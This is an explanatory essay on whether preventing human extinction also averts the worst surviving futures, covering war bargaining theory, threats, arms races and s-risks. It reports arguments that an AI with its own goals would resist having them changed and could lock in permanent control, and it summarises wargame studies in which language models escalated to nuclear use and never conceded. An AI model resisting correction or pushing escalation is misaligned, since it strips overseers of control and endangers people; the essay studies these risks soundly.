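# War and arms races among the worst non-extinction futures, and whether preventing extinction steers away from them

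## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Extinction-risk reduction is any effort that lowers the chance that humanity dies out. Examples include nuclear arms control, surveillance for new pandemics and research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Preventing extinction does not settle what kind of future the survivors get. A non-extinction outcome is any future, good or bad, in which humanity or its successors survive, and some of these outcomes could be worse than extinction.

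One reassuring view is that work to prevent extinction also protects against the worst futures in which humanity survives. Its best-known statement is in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good. Brauner and Grosse-Holz write that preventing extinction "may also steer the world away from" some of the worst futures with survivors, which they think "likely involve war, violence and arms races".

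That sentence contains two claims. The first is that, among the outcomes in which humanity survives, the worst would probably involve war, violence and arms races. The second is that working to prevent extinction now makes those outcomes less likely. Either could be true without the other. War might be the main cause of terrible futures, while asteroid tracking does nothing to prevent war. Or preventing extinction might make the world more peaceful, while the worst futures have another cause, such as a stable and quite peaceful tyranny.

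Brauner and Grosse-Holz hedged both claims, using "may" and "some of" in one and "likely" in the other. They argued that most extinction risk comes from technologies that let a single actor start the disaster, deliberately or by mistake, so reducing it requires coordination. The broadest efforts promote coordination and peace directly. Narrower ones build cooperation within one field, as nuclear non-proliferation does, or set up systems such as disease surveillance that make states feel less threatened. They reasoned that a more coordinated and peaceful society then makes more careful decisions, especially about AI. They gave no historical case or estimate for any of these steps, and they granted that narrower efforts probably do less for peace than broad ones.

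They were also most confident in the value of reducing extinction risk from causes other than AI. In the heading of their conclusion, they call the expected value of reducing extinction risk "from non-AI causes" robustly positive. Part of the reason is that they thought this work also helps prevent lesser catastrophes, but that AI which escapes human control would be more likely to kill everyone than to cause a disaster with survivors.

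### How to read "likely involve"

The claim about the worst outcomes concerns the share of terrible futures that involve war, not the share of futures with war that turn out terrible. Suppose, with invented figures, that 400 out of 1,000 possible surviving futures contain major wars, that 10 of the 1,000 are terrible, and that 8 of those 10 are among the 400. War then occurs in 80 per cent of the terrible futures, although only 2 per cent of the futures with war are terrible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz need something like the first figure, but the second could be tiny without hurting their case. They also need war to be a cause of the terrible outcomes in those eight futures, because preventing a war that merely accompanies a tyranny would leave the tyranny in place.

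Other passages of the same article don't fit the sentence well. When discussing whether later generations could decide against settling space, Brauner and Grosse-Holz attributed most of the future's expected badness to worlds that indifferent or malicious agents control. They described some of the most discussed risks of vast suffering as side effects of what powerful agents do for other reasons. In a footnote, they considered rivals who create suffering minds to blackmail one another, but they expected such scenarios to use few resources because failing to cooperate leaves everyone worse off.

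These passages are compatible if read charitably. An indifferent ruler might come to power through a war or an arms race and then reign for a very long time without either. That future would "involve" war as the route to it, and the suffering would come later. The claim is much more plausible on this reading, but it then depends on a causal explanation that the article does not give.

### Extinction and other permanent losses

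Extinction means that humanity dies out and leaves no successors. Existential risk is broader, covering the risk of extinction or of any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of that potential. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* points out that Ord did not intend his focus on humanity to exclude other animals or humanity's descendants.

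Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) divides existential catastrophes into four classes based on technological maturity. This is roughly the point at which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that is feasible.

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never gets there. It might collapse and fail to recover, level off, or rise and collapse again and again.
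- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irreparably flawed, for instance because it never puts its powers to good use.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

Only the first class is extinction, so a world could escape extinction and still suffer an existential catastrophe. War could plausibly contribute to any of the other three. Repeated wars might cause repeated collapse, and a victor might impose a badly flawed order on everyone else.

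The definition of existential catastrophe is unsettled. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) surveys the candidate definitions and asks whether such a catastrophe is a loss of potential or a loss of expected value, meaning the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. The choice affects whether a war counts as an existential catastrophe. If a world war left a 95 per cent chance of permanent dictatorship, most of the expected value would be gone, but a good future would still be possible, so someone who defines catastrophe as a loss of potential could say that it had not happened yet.

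A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people and breaks societies down, but from which humanity could recover. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing such catastrophes has about half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction.

Lock-in is a state in which values or a distribution of power become very hard to change. It matters because it makes the effects of an event permanent. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-negligible* gives authoritarian systems that lock in oppression as one example of a future to fear. Lock-in need not be bad, since a durable peace would also count.

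An arms race is a competitive build-up of military or strategic technology in which each side responds to the other. Brauner and Grosse-Holz had in mind a race to build AI with general human-level abilities, perhaps among states already made hostile to each other by war or scarcity. They feared that such a race could produce outcomes nobody could later correct. Their sentence lists "war" and "arms races" separately because an arms race could do this harm without any fighting.

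### What makes an outcome one of the worst

How bad futures rank depends mainly on how many beings suffer, how intensely, and for how long. A war that wrecks the lives of a billion people for ten years causes ten billion person-years of misery, while a regime that makes a billion people equally miserable for ten thousand years causes a thousand times as much. By this measure, even an enormous war ranks low unless it leads to harm that lasts or spreads.

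An s-risk is a risk of a future at the far end of this range, with suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. In *S-risks*, a 2017 talk for the Foundational Research Institute, Max Daniel sorted risks by scope (how many individuals they affect, including future ones) and severity (how bad things are for each), with s-risks extreme in both. He compared their severity with that of factory farming but said their scope would be far greater.

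Daniel described conflict as only one of the ways such an outcome could happen. People might create huge numbers of artificial beings that can suffer but cannot say so. A powerful AI with some unrelated goal might run suffering minds because they were useful to it. In a conflict, competitors for the same resources might harm others to get their way, even if they all disliked the suffering. The list counts somewhat against the claim that war will probably be involved, although it contains no probabilities.

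The definition sets an absolute threshold for suffering, so even a mostly happy future can count as an s-risk. Daniel gives the example of a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, which he notes some people might consider the fulfilment of humanity's potential. *S-risks*, an overview by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on high-impact careers, notes that definitions vary and that people often use the term only for futures worse than extinction. The organisation guesses that s-risks in this narrower sense are much less likely than extinction. It says that a perpetual totalitarian dictatorship could be worse than extinction, and that s-risk researchers often worry about even worse outcomes.

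Which futures count as worst depends on one's ethics. On a suffering-focused view, which gives preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness, a large and mostly happy civilisation may rank below an empty universe if enough of its members suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz gave made-up scores to the same future under indifferent rulers: −100 on a view of this kind and −5 on a view that also values creating good things. The claim that the worst futures involve war therefore combines a moral judgement about which futures are worst with a prediction about how they would come about.

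### Survival and the quality of survival

An effort against extinction can change two things, and a short sum keeps them apart. Let p be the probability that humanity survives and V the value of the future if it does, with extinction set at zero. The expected value of the future is then p × V. An effort raises the probability of survival by Δp and changes the value of the surviving future by ΔV. Multiplying out (p + Δp) × (V + ΔV) and subtracting the original p × V gives, to a close approximation:

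change in expected value ≈ V × Δp + p × ΔV

The approximation drops Δp × ΔV, which is tiny when both changes are small. The first term is the value of making survival more likely. The second is the value of making the future better if we survive, which includes steering away from war and arms races.

In this example, the chance of survival is 90 per cent (p = 0.9), and an effort raises it by a tenth of a percentage point (Δp = 0.001). The effort also raises the value of the surviving future by 0.2 on a scale where 100 is very good. A one-in-a-thousand chance of turning a future worth −100 into one worth 100 could produce that gain. The table shows the calculation for this effort and for two with less favourable effects.

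| Value of survival (V) | Change in quality (ΔV) | V × Δp | p × ΔV | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| −50 | 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| −50 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 100 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.18 | −0.08 |

In the second row, the surviving future is bad on balance, but the effort is still worth making because the gain from improving that future outweighs the harm of making it more likely. With these figures, the effort stays worthwhile until V falls below −180. The third row removes the improvement, and the effort becomes harmful. In a talk for the Foundational Research Institute, Daniel placed disaster shelters and some pandemic prevention roughly in this category, because they may make survival more likely but, to a first approximation, do not change how the future goes for the survivors. In the last row, survival is very good, but the effort does harm because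 it makes the surviving future slightly worse, as it might if it provoked an arms race.

Lukas Gloor, whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote in a footnote, weighed the same two terms from a suffering-focused standpoint. He found the matter hard to assess, but tentatively judged that the gains in stability, arms-race prevention and values did not outweigh the higher chance of a vast future with vast suffering.

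Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses a closely related model, in which the value of the future is roughly the product of Surviving and Flourishing. If the chance of survival is 80 per cent and the surviving future would be 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one, raising Flourishing by one percentage point does eight times as much good as raising Surviving by one. The model assumes that Flourishing is positive, so it leaves out cases like V = −50. "Survival" here requires not only staying alive but also avoiding anything that locks the world into a future of almost no value. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* concludes that an effort's value depends on how it changes the future after survival, as well as on how it changes the odds of survival.

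The sum makes two simplifications. First, it sets the value of extinction at zero, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued that another species, extraterrestrials or an uncontrolled AI might settle space in humanity's place. If that alternative were worth −60, a human future worth −50 would be better, and the survival term would turn positive. Second, the sum assumes that the futures an effort saves are worth the same as other surviving futures. MacAskill (2025) rejects this assumption in *Introducing Better Futures*.

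### Three separate questions

Survival is good if V is positive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought it probably is on many moral views, but they were very uncertain. When they extrapolated from today's humans and animals, the result was positive if they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, but negative if they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals such as insects more weight. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a reply to their article, puts more emphasis on the uncertainties.

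The claim about war and arms races concerns only ΔV, which determines whether an effort has good side effects. Someone can therefore accept the claim even if they think human survival is bad, and someone who thinks survival is very good can reject it and still support reducing extinction risk for the sake of the first term alone.

Whether the effort is the best use of resources depends on what else the same money and labour could do. The first effort in the table is worth 0.28. A rival that costs the same, doesn't change the odds of survival and improves the surviving future by 0.5 is worth 0.45. Both do good, but a donor who could fund only one should choose the rival. Daniel, writing for the Foundational Research Institute, rejected the argument that s-risks are the worst risks and that preventing them must therefore be the best thing to do, because it leaves out how probable they are,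 how far anyone can reduce them and how many people are already trying. Brauner and Grosse-Holz did not claim to have compared extinction-risk reduction with other uses of the same resources. They recommended it as a key part of a wider portfolio, and suggested that broad work for peace and coordination might be among the most promising ways to improve the future.

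## How could war produce suffering on a vast and lasting scale?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz did not explain how war would lead to the worst futures. An explanation has to cover why wars happen at all, given how much they harm everyone who fights them. It also has to cover how a conflict could cause far more suffering than the fighting itself, and keep causing it long after the fighting ends.

### Why states fight when a deal would be better

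In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) argues that both sides know before a war that they will suffer losses in it. Both would therefore do better to agree at the start to whatever settlement they reach at the end. An explanation of a war has to show what stopped them from making that deal, not just that each side had something to gain from fighting.

In Fearon's model, states A and B dispute a prize that they could divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole prize, which is worth 1. The costs of war to each side are c_A and c_B. If neither side likes to gamble, war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A therefore prefers any share above p − c_A to war, and B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than p + c_B. Because both costs are positive, p + c_B is higher than p − c_A, and both sides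 prefer any division between them to fighting. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

Two sides, A and B, dispute a province that yields 10 a year for 20 years, or 200 in all. A would win a war for it with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to A and 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70 to B. Those values add up to 180 rather than 200 because the war destroys 20. Any split that gives A between 110 and 130, and B the rest, is better for both than war.

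Rational leaders might still fail to reach such a deal because each side knows things about its own strength or determination that the other doesn't, and has a reason to lie about them. Suppose A and B each believe that they would win with probability 0.6. Each then demands at least 110, but the province is worth only 200, so no division can satisfy both. Talking may not correct their beliefs, because a weak state gains by pretending to be strong and its rival therefore has little reason to believe what it says. A strong state may be unable to prove its strength without revealing its war plans, which would make them less likely to work. Sometimes a state can convince its rival only by taking a step that risks war. A state may even fight to build a reputation. Fearon gives the example of a small nation, such as the Finns or the Chechens, that fights a losing war against a much larger neighbour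 to show that it is hard to subjugate.

Deals can also fail when neither side is hiding anything. In a commitment problem, a deal would benefit both sides, but one of them cannot bind itself to keep it. Suppose that A's chance of winning the province will rise from 0.6 to 0.9 after the first year, perhaps because A is about to deploy a new weapon. If B fights now, it gets 70, as before. If B waits, A can give it at most 10 in the first year, the province's whole yield for that year. After that, 190 of the prize remains, and war is worth 0.1 × 190 − 10 = 9 to B, so A need not leave it more than that. B attacks now because waiting is worth at most 19 to it, compared with 70 from fighting.

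A could promise B 4 a year for all 20 years, which would give B 80 and A 120, each 10 more than they would get by fighting. But once A is stronger, keeping the promise would leave it with 114 of the remaining 190, when it could demand 181. B can foresee this, so it can't rely on the promise unless A can bind itself, even though nobody has lied or miscalculated. As Fearon stresses, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later.

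The shift in power can be quite small. With these figures, B attacks even if A's chance will rise only from 0.6 to 0.64, because A has a single year's yield with which to compensate B for a worse bargain over the next 19. Fearon's general version has an endless series of periods, in which each side values the next period's gains at a fraction δ of this period's. A's chance of winning rises once, from p₁ to p₂, and B attacks whenever:

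δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

The more patient the two sides are (the closer δ is to 1), the smaller the shift that triggers a war. If p₁ is 0.6 and war would cost B one period's yield, A's chance has to reach about 0.68 for war to break out when δ is 0.9, but only about 0.61 when δ is 0.99. Expensive wars make B more cautious. In the province example, where A's chance rises to 0.9, B would accept its decline if war cost it more than 70. Fearon notes that a rising state like A may also have reason to give away or limit its new strength so that its rival doesn't attack.

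An advantage in striking first creates a similar problem. If attacking rather than defending raised a side's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, at least one side would gain by attacking however the province was divided. Fearon doubted that this often causes war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 strongly believed that striking first gave an advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. He thought such advantages were more likely to narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, making other problems harder to solve.

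Fearon also considered prizes that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but he thought payments or concessions on other issues could usually compensate the side that went without. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are really commitment problems too.

Fearon's model is better at explaining how war is possible than at predicting any given war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon also left out leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the burdens. He thought such leaders were very important in practice, and they matter a good deal for the worst outcomes.

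### What an ordinary war lacks

A war of this kind wastes resources and lives, but it ends. It could lead to an s-risk only if someone had the means to cause suffering on an unprecedented scale, a reason to cause or allow it, and enough control to keep it going.

The Center on Long-Term Risk researches how to prevent s-risks, especially those that could arise from AI. Its *Risk factors for s-risks* lists conditions that make such outcomes more likely or more severe. The first is advanced technology. Settling space would multiply the number of beings who could suffer, and simulations detailed enough to contain minds might too. The list also includes weak security and law enforcement, polarised values, and a lack of effort to prevent s-risks, which may come from ignorance, indifference or the pressure of an arms race.

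The article's guess is that a world with all four conditions would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because a society's strengths in some areas can partly make up for its failures in others. For example, a government that fairly balances everyone's values might prevent much suffering even if few of its citizens cared about preventing it. A great war could plausibly remove several of these safeguards at once by breaking down law, deepening hatred and leaving people little time for distant risks. It could also destroy the industry needed for space settlement, which would limit how far the suffering could spread.

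DiGiovanni acknowledges in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that it is controversial whether simulated minds could suffer. If they couldn't, the largest of these scenarios would need huge populations of biological beings instead.

Duration is the harder condition to meet. DiGiovanni calls a locked-in condition of the world a "persistent state", and a war could determine which one the world enters. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that s-risks depend on the state of civilisation once it has stabilised with every feasible technology. The order in which it acquires those technologies matters more for extinction, since one dangerous invention could wipe out humanity before it reaches that point. On this view, even a short and nearly bloodless war could lead to one of the worst outcomes if it put the wrong victor in permanent control.

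### Threats, and what happens when they fail

Hostage-takers can profit from suffering without wanting it. They threaten something the other side values and hope never to carry out the threat. In its overview of s-risks, 80,000 Hours lists strategic interactions that leave everyone worse off as a possible source of deliberate harm, and suggests that international cooperation would reduce the incentives for war, hostage-taking and torture.

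Suppose a threatener demands 10 from a target. If the target refuses, the threatener can spend 2 to cause harm that the target would pay 50 to avoid. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat costs 2 and gains nothing, so a threatener who decides case by case will back down. A target who knows this will refuse. The threatener therefore needs to commit in advance to carrying out the threat or build a reputation for following through.

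Now suppose that it has done so, but half of all targets refuse anyway, and it cannot tell beforehand which ones will. On average, each threat gains it 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4 and does 25 worth of harm to the target, not counting what targets give up when they comply. Threatening stays profitable as long as fewer than five targets in six refuse. Suffering happens regularly in this example, although nobody likes it, because threateners cannot tell who will give in.

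In this example, the size of the harm doesn't affect the threatener's costs. If technology made a harm of 5,000 to the target as easy to inflict as a harm of 50, a threatener would have reason to choose the larger threat, since more targets might give in to it. This is how threats could reach an extreme scale. An agent that controlled enough computers might threaten to create suffering minds, provided that the other side cared about them. People who care about more kinds of beings therefore give a threatener more ways to threaten them. The Center on Long-Term Risk remarks in a footnote that greater compassion might increase the risk of deliberately caused suffering, although it reduces the risk from indifference.

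The numbers partly support Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who expected this kind of blackmail to use few resources. Threatening a target known never to give in is unprofitable, because the threatener loses 2 and gains nothing. If most powerful agents could convince others that they would never give in, threats might become rare. Some researchers are also looking for ways to make failed threats harmless, such as giving an AI a surrogate goal, so that threats would target something harmless instead. But it is hard to make a refusal credible in disputes between strangers or enemies, and in the example, some doubt about who will refuse is enough to make threats worthwhile.

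Threats seem more likely to produce extreme suffering than permanent suffering. Once a threatener has carried out a threat, it has no further use for the suffering, except to keep up its reputation, and would normally stop inflicting it. The suffering would last if the threatener had set up an automatic process that nobody could later switch off, or if many agents kept threatening one another indefinitely.

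### Hatred and revenge

The bargaining model assumes that both sides dislike fighting. Fearon notes an exception for states that enjoy it for its own sake, and hatred can come close to this. Suppose that A's rulers still face a war cost of 10 but value the suffering that the fighting inflicts on B at 30, whether or not they win the province. War is then worth 120 − 10 + 30 = 140 to them and still 70 to B. The total of 210 is more than the province is worth, so there is no bargaining range. B could offer A something else, but it is hard to compensate a rival that wants B to suffer.

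The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that strongly opposed values make it more likely that some actors will want to harm others out of hatred, sadism or vengeance, including vengeance for wrongs that never happened. War could create both real and imagined grievances. Unlike someone making a threat, an avenger wants the harm even when it achieves nothing else, and so has no reason to stop once the bargaining is over.

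Human revenge is usually limited because avengers grow tired or die, their victims escape, and their successors often care about other things. For revenge to cause vast and lasting suffering, a victor would need complete control over the people it hated and a way to preserve its hatred across generations. DiGiovanni suggests that AI systems might become vengeful if selection pressures like those that made humans vengeful also shaped them. Such an AI could act on its motives very efficiently if it gained enough power to keep others from interfering. It is unclear how likely training is to produce such motives.

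### Malevolent rulers

A cruel ruler could cause vast suffering without a bargaining failure or popular hatred. DiGiovanni, citing 2020 work by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, writes that future actors might cause suffering deliberately, as past dictators have. Such rulers are extreme cases of the leaders Fearon set aside. They suffer little from the harm they order, and some may enjoy it.

War could help such a person take power, since a state fighting for survival often gives its leaders wider authority and tolerates methods it would otherwise reject. Victory could then extend that ruler's control to territory where rivals used to offer some protection. But malevolent people also come to power without war, through coups, elections or promotion within a ruling party, and new technology might be enough to keep them there. 80,000 Hours describes how AI, surveillance or new weapons could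 concentrate power in whoever controls them and so lead to a perpetual dictatorship.

Dictators have so far been mortal and have depended on officials and soldiers who might disobey. A ruler would need to escape both limits for cruelty to last. Machines could replace many of the people who enforce orders. Radical life extension might keep the ruler alive, or an AI might preserve the ruler's aims after death. DiGiovanni argues that an AI with its own goals will generally try to stop anyone from changing them, because a future version with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. The first AI that could defeat its competitors and protect its goals might therefore create a lasting state of the world, which would be terrible if the AI had taken its goals from a sadist.

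Vast and lasting suffering could occur even if well-defended powers were at peace. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that technology favouring defence may be an even bigger concern for s-risks than technology favouring attack. States usually fear strong offensive weapons, which give an advantage to whoever strikes first. But if astronomical distances made each civilisation impossible to invade, its neighbours could no longer deter it from doing terrible things within its own territory. This scenario is evidence against the claim that the worst outcomes probably involve war, because many secure tyrannies could exist without fighting, though war might have decided who ruled them.

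### Would more capable agents cooperate?

These routes look more dangerous if the parties are advanced AI systems. Such systems might bargain for states or companies or pursue their own goals, and they might control far more resources than any government has had. The Center on Long-Term Risk works on preventing conflict between them, and Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the center gives reasons to doubt that they would reliably cooperate. DiGiovanni considers research into AI designs that are less prone to destructive conflict one of the most robust ways to reduce s-risks.

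He also argues that getting AI systems to do what people intend is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks. It might not be sufficient because two systems that faithfully served hostile governments would inherit the governments' dispute and their inability to trust each other.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz were more hopeful. They expected future agents to develop good tools for coordination and use them a lot, because compromise usually benefits everyone involved. But in game theory, rational agents can systematically pass up enormous gains from a deal. In the example of the province, B attacks because it has reasoned correctly, so a more intelligent B would attack too.

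Whether greater capability helps depends on which obstacle it removes. An AI system might overcome the problem of private information by letting its rival inspect its code, an option human leaders don't have. But an inspection that proved its strength might also expose its weaknesses, much as a general who explains a war plan helps the enemy defeat it. Each side would therefore want to reveal only some facts, and would remain unsure what the other was hiding.

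Commitment is the more promising case. If A could change its own goals so that it would keep to 6 a year even after it became stronger, and B could check the change, B would have no reason to attack. But the same ability would also make threats credible, and it could lead both sides to commit too early. Suppose A irrevocably commits to taking at least 125 of the 200 and B, before learning of this, commits to taking at least 85. Either demand alone would leave the other side better off than war, but together they come to 210, and neither side can back down.

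Advanced AI might also make commitment problems more common. If one new system could greatly strengthen its owner within months, rivals would often expect the balance of power to shift soon. Agents that cared about the very distant future would be patient, and Fearon's formula implies that a smaller shift is enough to make attacking worthwhile for patient agents. Patience without binding agreements therefore makes war more likely in this setting, although Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who expected the future to favour patient agents, saw that as a reason for optimism.

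The reply shows that intelligence does not guarantee cooperation, but not how often cooperation would fail. Better ways to verify facts and make binding commitments would prevent many of the wars in the model, and advanced agents may well settle nearly all their disputes. But if those agents had enough resources, one failure in a great many disputes might cause more suffering than every past war. DiGiovanni himself thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction.

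Successful cooperation may not help everyone. Two powers can divide a province peacefully without asking the people who live there. Powerful agents might similarly reach an efficient deal that lets each mistreat minds that had no part in the bargaining. The Center on Long-Term Risk is somewhat optimistic because it expects that even a little concern for suffering could prevent much of it if the compromise gave that concern fair weight.

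### Crises simulated with language models

Researchers have put current language models in charge of imaginary states, though no advanced AI systems have yet bargained over a planet. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), three models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games over 329 turns, in scenarios ranging from a contest for resources to a threat to a regime's survival.

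On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew about it. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level of nuclear escalation.

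| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical weapons | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic strikes target the enemy's homeland. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. Both all-out wars attributed to GPT-5.2 resulted from the accident rule, which raised its already extreme choices to the maximum.

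Press reports differ on how often the simulated games involved tactical nuclear weapons. Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* reports that at least one side used them in 95 per cent of games, while Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives a figure of about 75 per cent. The reports may be counting different things. The three models' individual rates average 76 per cent, and the share of games in which at least one player used such weapons could well be higher.

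The results on bargaining matter more here than the exact rate of nuclear use. Eight of the options involved giving ground, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The models sometimes reduced their violence, but never in exchange for a settlement. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Opponents backed down only about 25 per cent of the time, according to Live Science, which notes that the study had not been peer reviewed. Payne found that conflict accelerated when both sides believed each other's threats, which counts against the view that credible commitments keep the peace.

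Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every match against a different model. In games with one, it always used them and won 75 per cent of its matches against other models. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. The game's design may also have discouraged compromise, because every match produced a winner and a losing player therefore had little reason to accept a modest share.

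Models chose to use nuclear weapons far less often in a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country faced the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 questions. They put each question to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, although the models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

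Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the choice of models can't explain the whole gap. A player in Payne's game had many turns in which to cross the nuclear threshold, faced an opponent that was also escalating, and could lose. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues asked for one choice from a short list, with no opponent to respond. Payne's design resembles a crisis more closely, but it covers only 21 games, while the benchmark has far more data on a much simpler task.

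The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some differences may be appropriate. They had no human answers for comparison, so their figures can't show whether the models are more warlike than people. They do report that Lamparth and colleagues, in an earlier simulation of a crisis between the United States and China, found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

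Nobody has yet explained this behaviour well. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game between two AI-led nuclear powers with a border dispute and concluded that the source of the escalation is still unknown. The models might be imitating the strategic writing in their training data or responding to how the game rewards them, and each explanation would call for a different remedy. Open-ended wargames have a further problem, according to Matlin (2026) in *Position*, because a language model may determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. He accepts such games as a way to expose failures, but not as proof that a system is safe enough to advise on real crises.

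For now, these experiments are better evidence about the risk of taking bad advice from AI in a crisis than about how advanced systems would bargain for themselves. None of them measured lasting suffering. A small check by Jensen and colleagues suggests that limiting the answer options can hide models' willingness to compromise. In the arms-control scenarios, the models could normally only cooperate or refuse, and some refused about 70 per cent of the time. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on conditions.

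## What lasting harm can an arms race do?

In the province example, A and B wanted the same land. States can also arm against each other when each would be content to keep what it has, and the build-up can do harm even if no war follows. It may make war more likely, or push people to use a dangerous technology before they have made it safe. It may also determine who controls the future and what values those people hold.

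### Why states that only want safety arm against each other

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that householders can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states rarely have such harmless options. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could seize German colonies and trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British objected that it could only be a weapon for attacking them. Jervis thinks they were right that the fleet was aimed at Britain, but that they often overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked from Germany.

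Jervis compares disarmament to a stag hunt. If all the hunters cooperate, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts that the others will cooperate does better to chase a rabbit. A British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan followed this logic. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off, and if both did, they would have spent a lot of money for nothing. The memorandum therefore favoured building, but Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

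A state most fears being the only one to cooperate when it could not survive the mistake. In the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Coming second would be as harmful as possible if the technology gave its first owner permanent control.

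The severity of the dilemma also depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose A spends an extra 100 on weapons, and each side can offset the other's latest spending with half as much. B then spends 50 on defences, A responds with 25, and the additions keep shrinking, so the whole race costs 200. If offsetting 100 took 120 instead, each round would be larger than the last, and the race would continue until one side ran out of money, made a deal or attacked. The dilemma is also less severe if states can distinguish a rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones, because a state can then protect itself without frightening others. However, *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) argues that the worst case is an intermediate advantage for the attacker, rather than an extreme one.

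Some races are a sensible response to a real threat. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks whether building up arms is the best way for a state to protect its security and other vital interests. If it is, arming is the right policy even if it provokes a war. A race is dangerous when a state arms although its situation doesn't call for it, because arming then makes the state less secure and war unnecessarily likely.

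The two world wars show how hard it is to judge at the time whether attack or defence has the advantage. Before 1914, most European leaders believed that attackers would win quickly and with few losses, so they armed heavily and reacted sharply to one another's military budgets. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than the enemy's territory. Britain and France learned from the war that defence was strong, and they were more relaxed about Germany afterwards. That would have worked well if Germany had been content with its position, but Hitler was looking for a way to overcome the defence.

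Glaser's test concerns the interests of the state that is arming. A build-up could pass it and still be terrible for humanity, because a government may rationally accept a small risk to everyone's future for a large gain in its own security.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, checked whether both sides in 99 military disputes had been building up their forces rapidly beforehand. Of the 28 disputes that followed such an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. He concluded that arms races are at least an early warning of escalation and may well play a central part in it.

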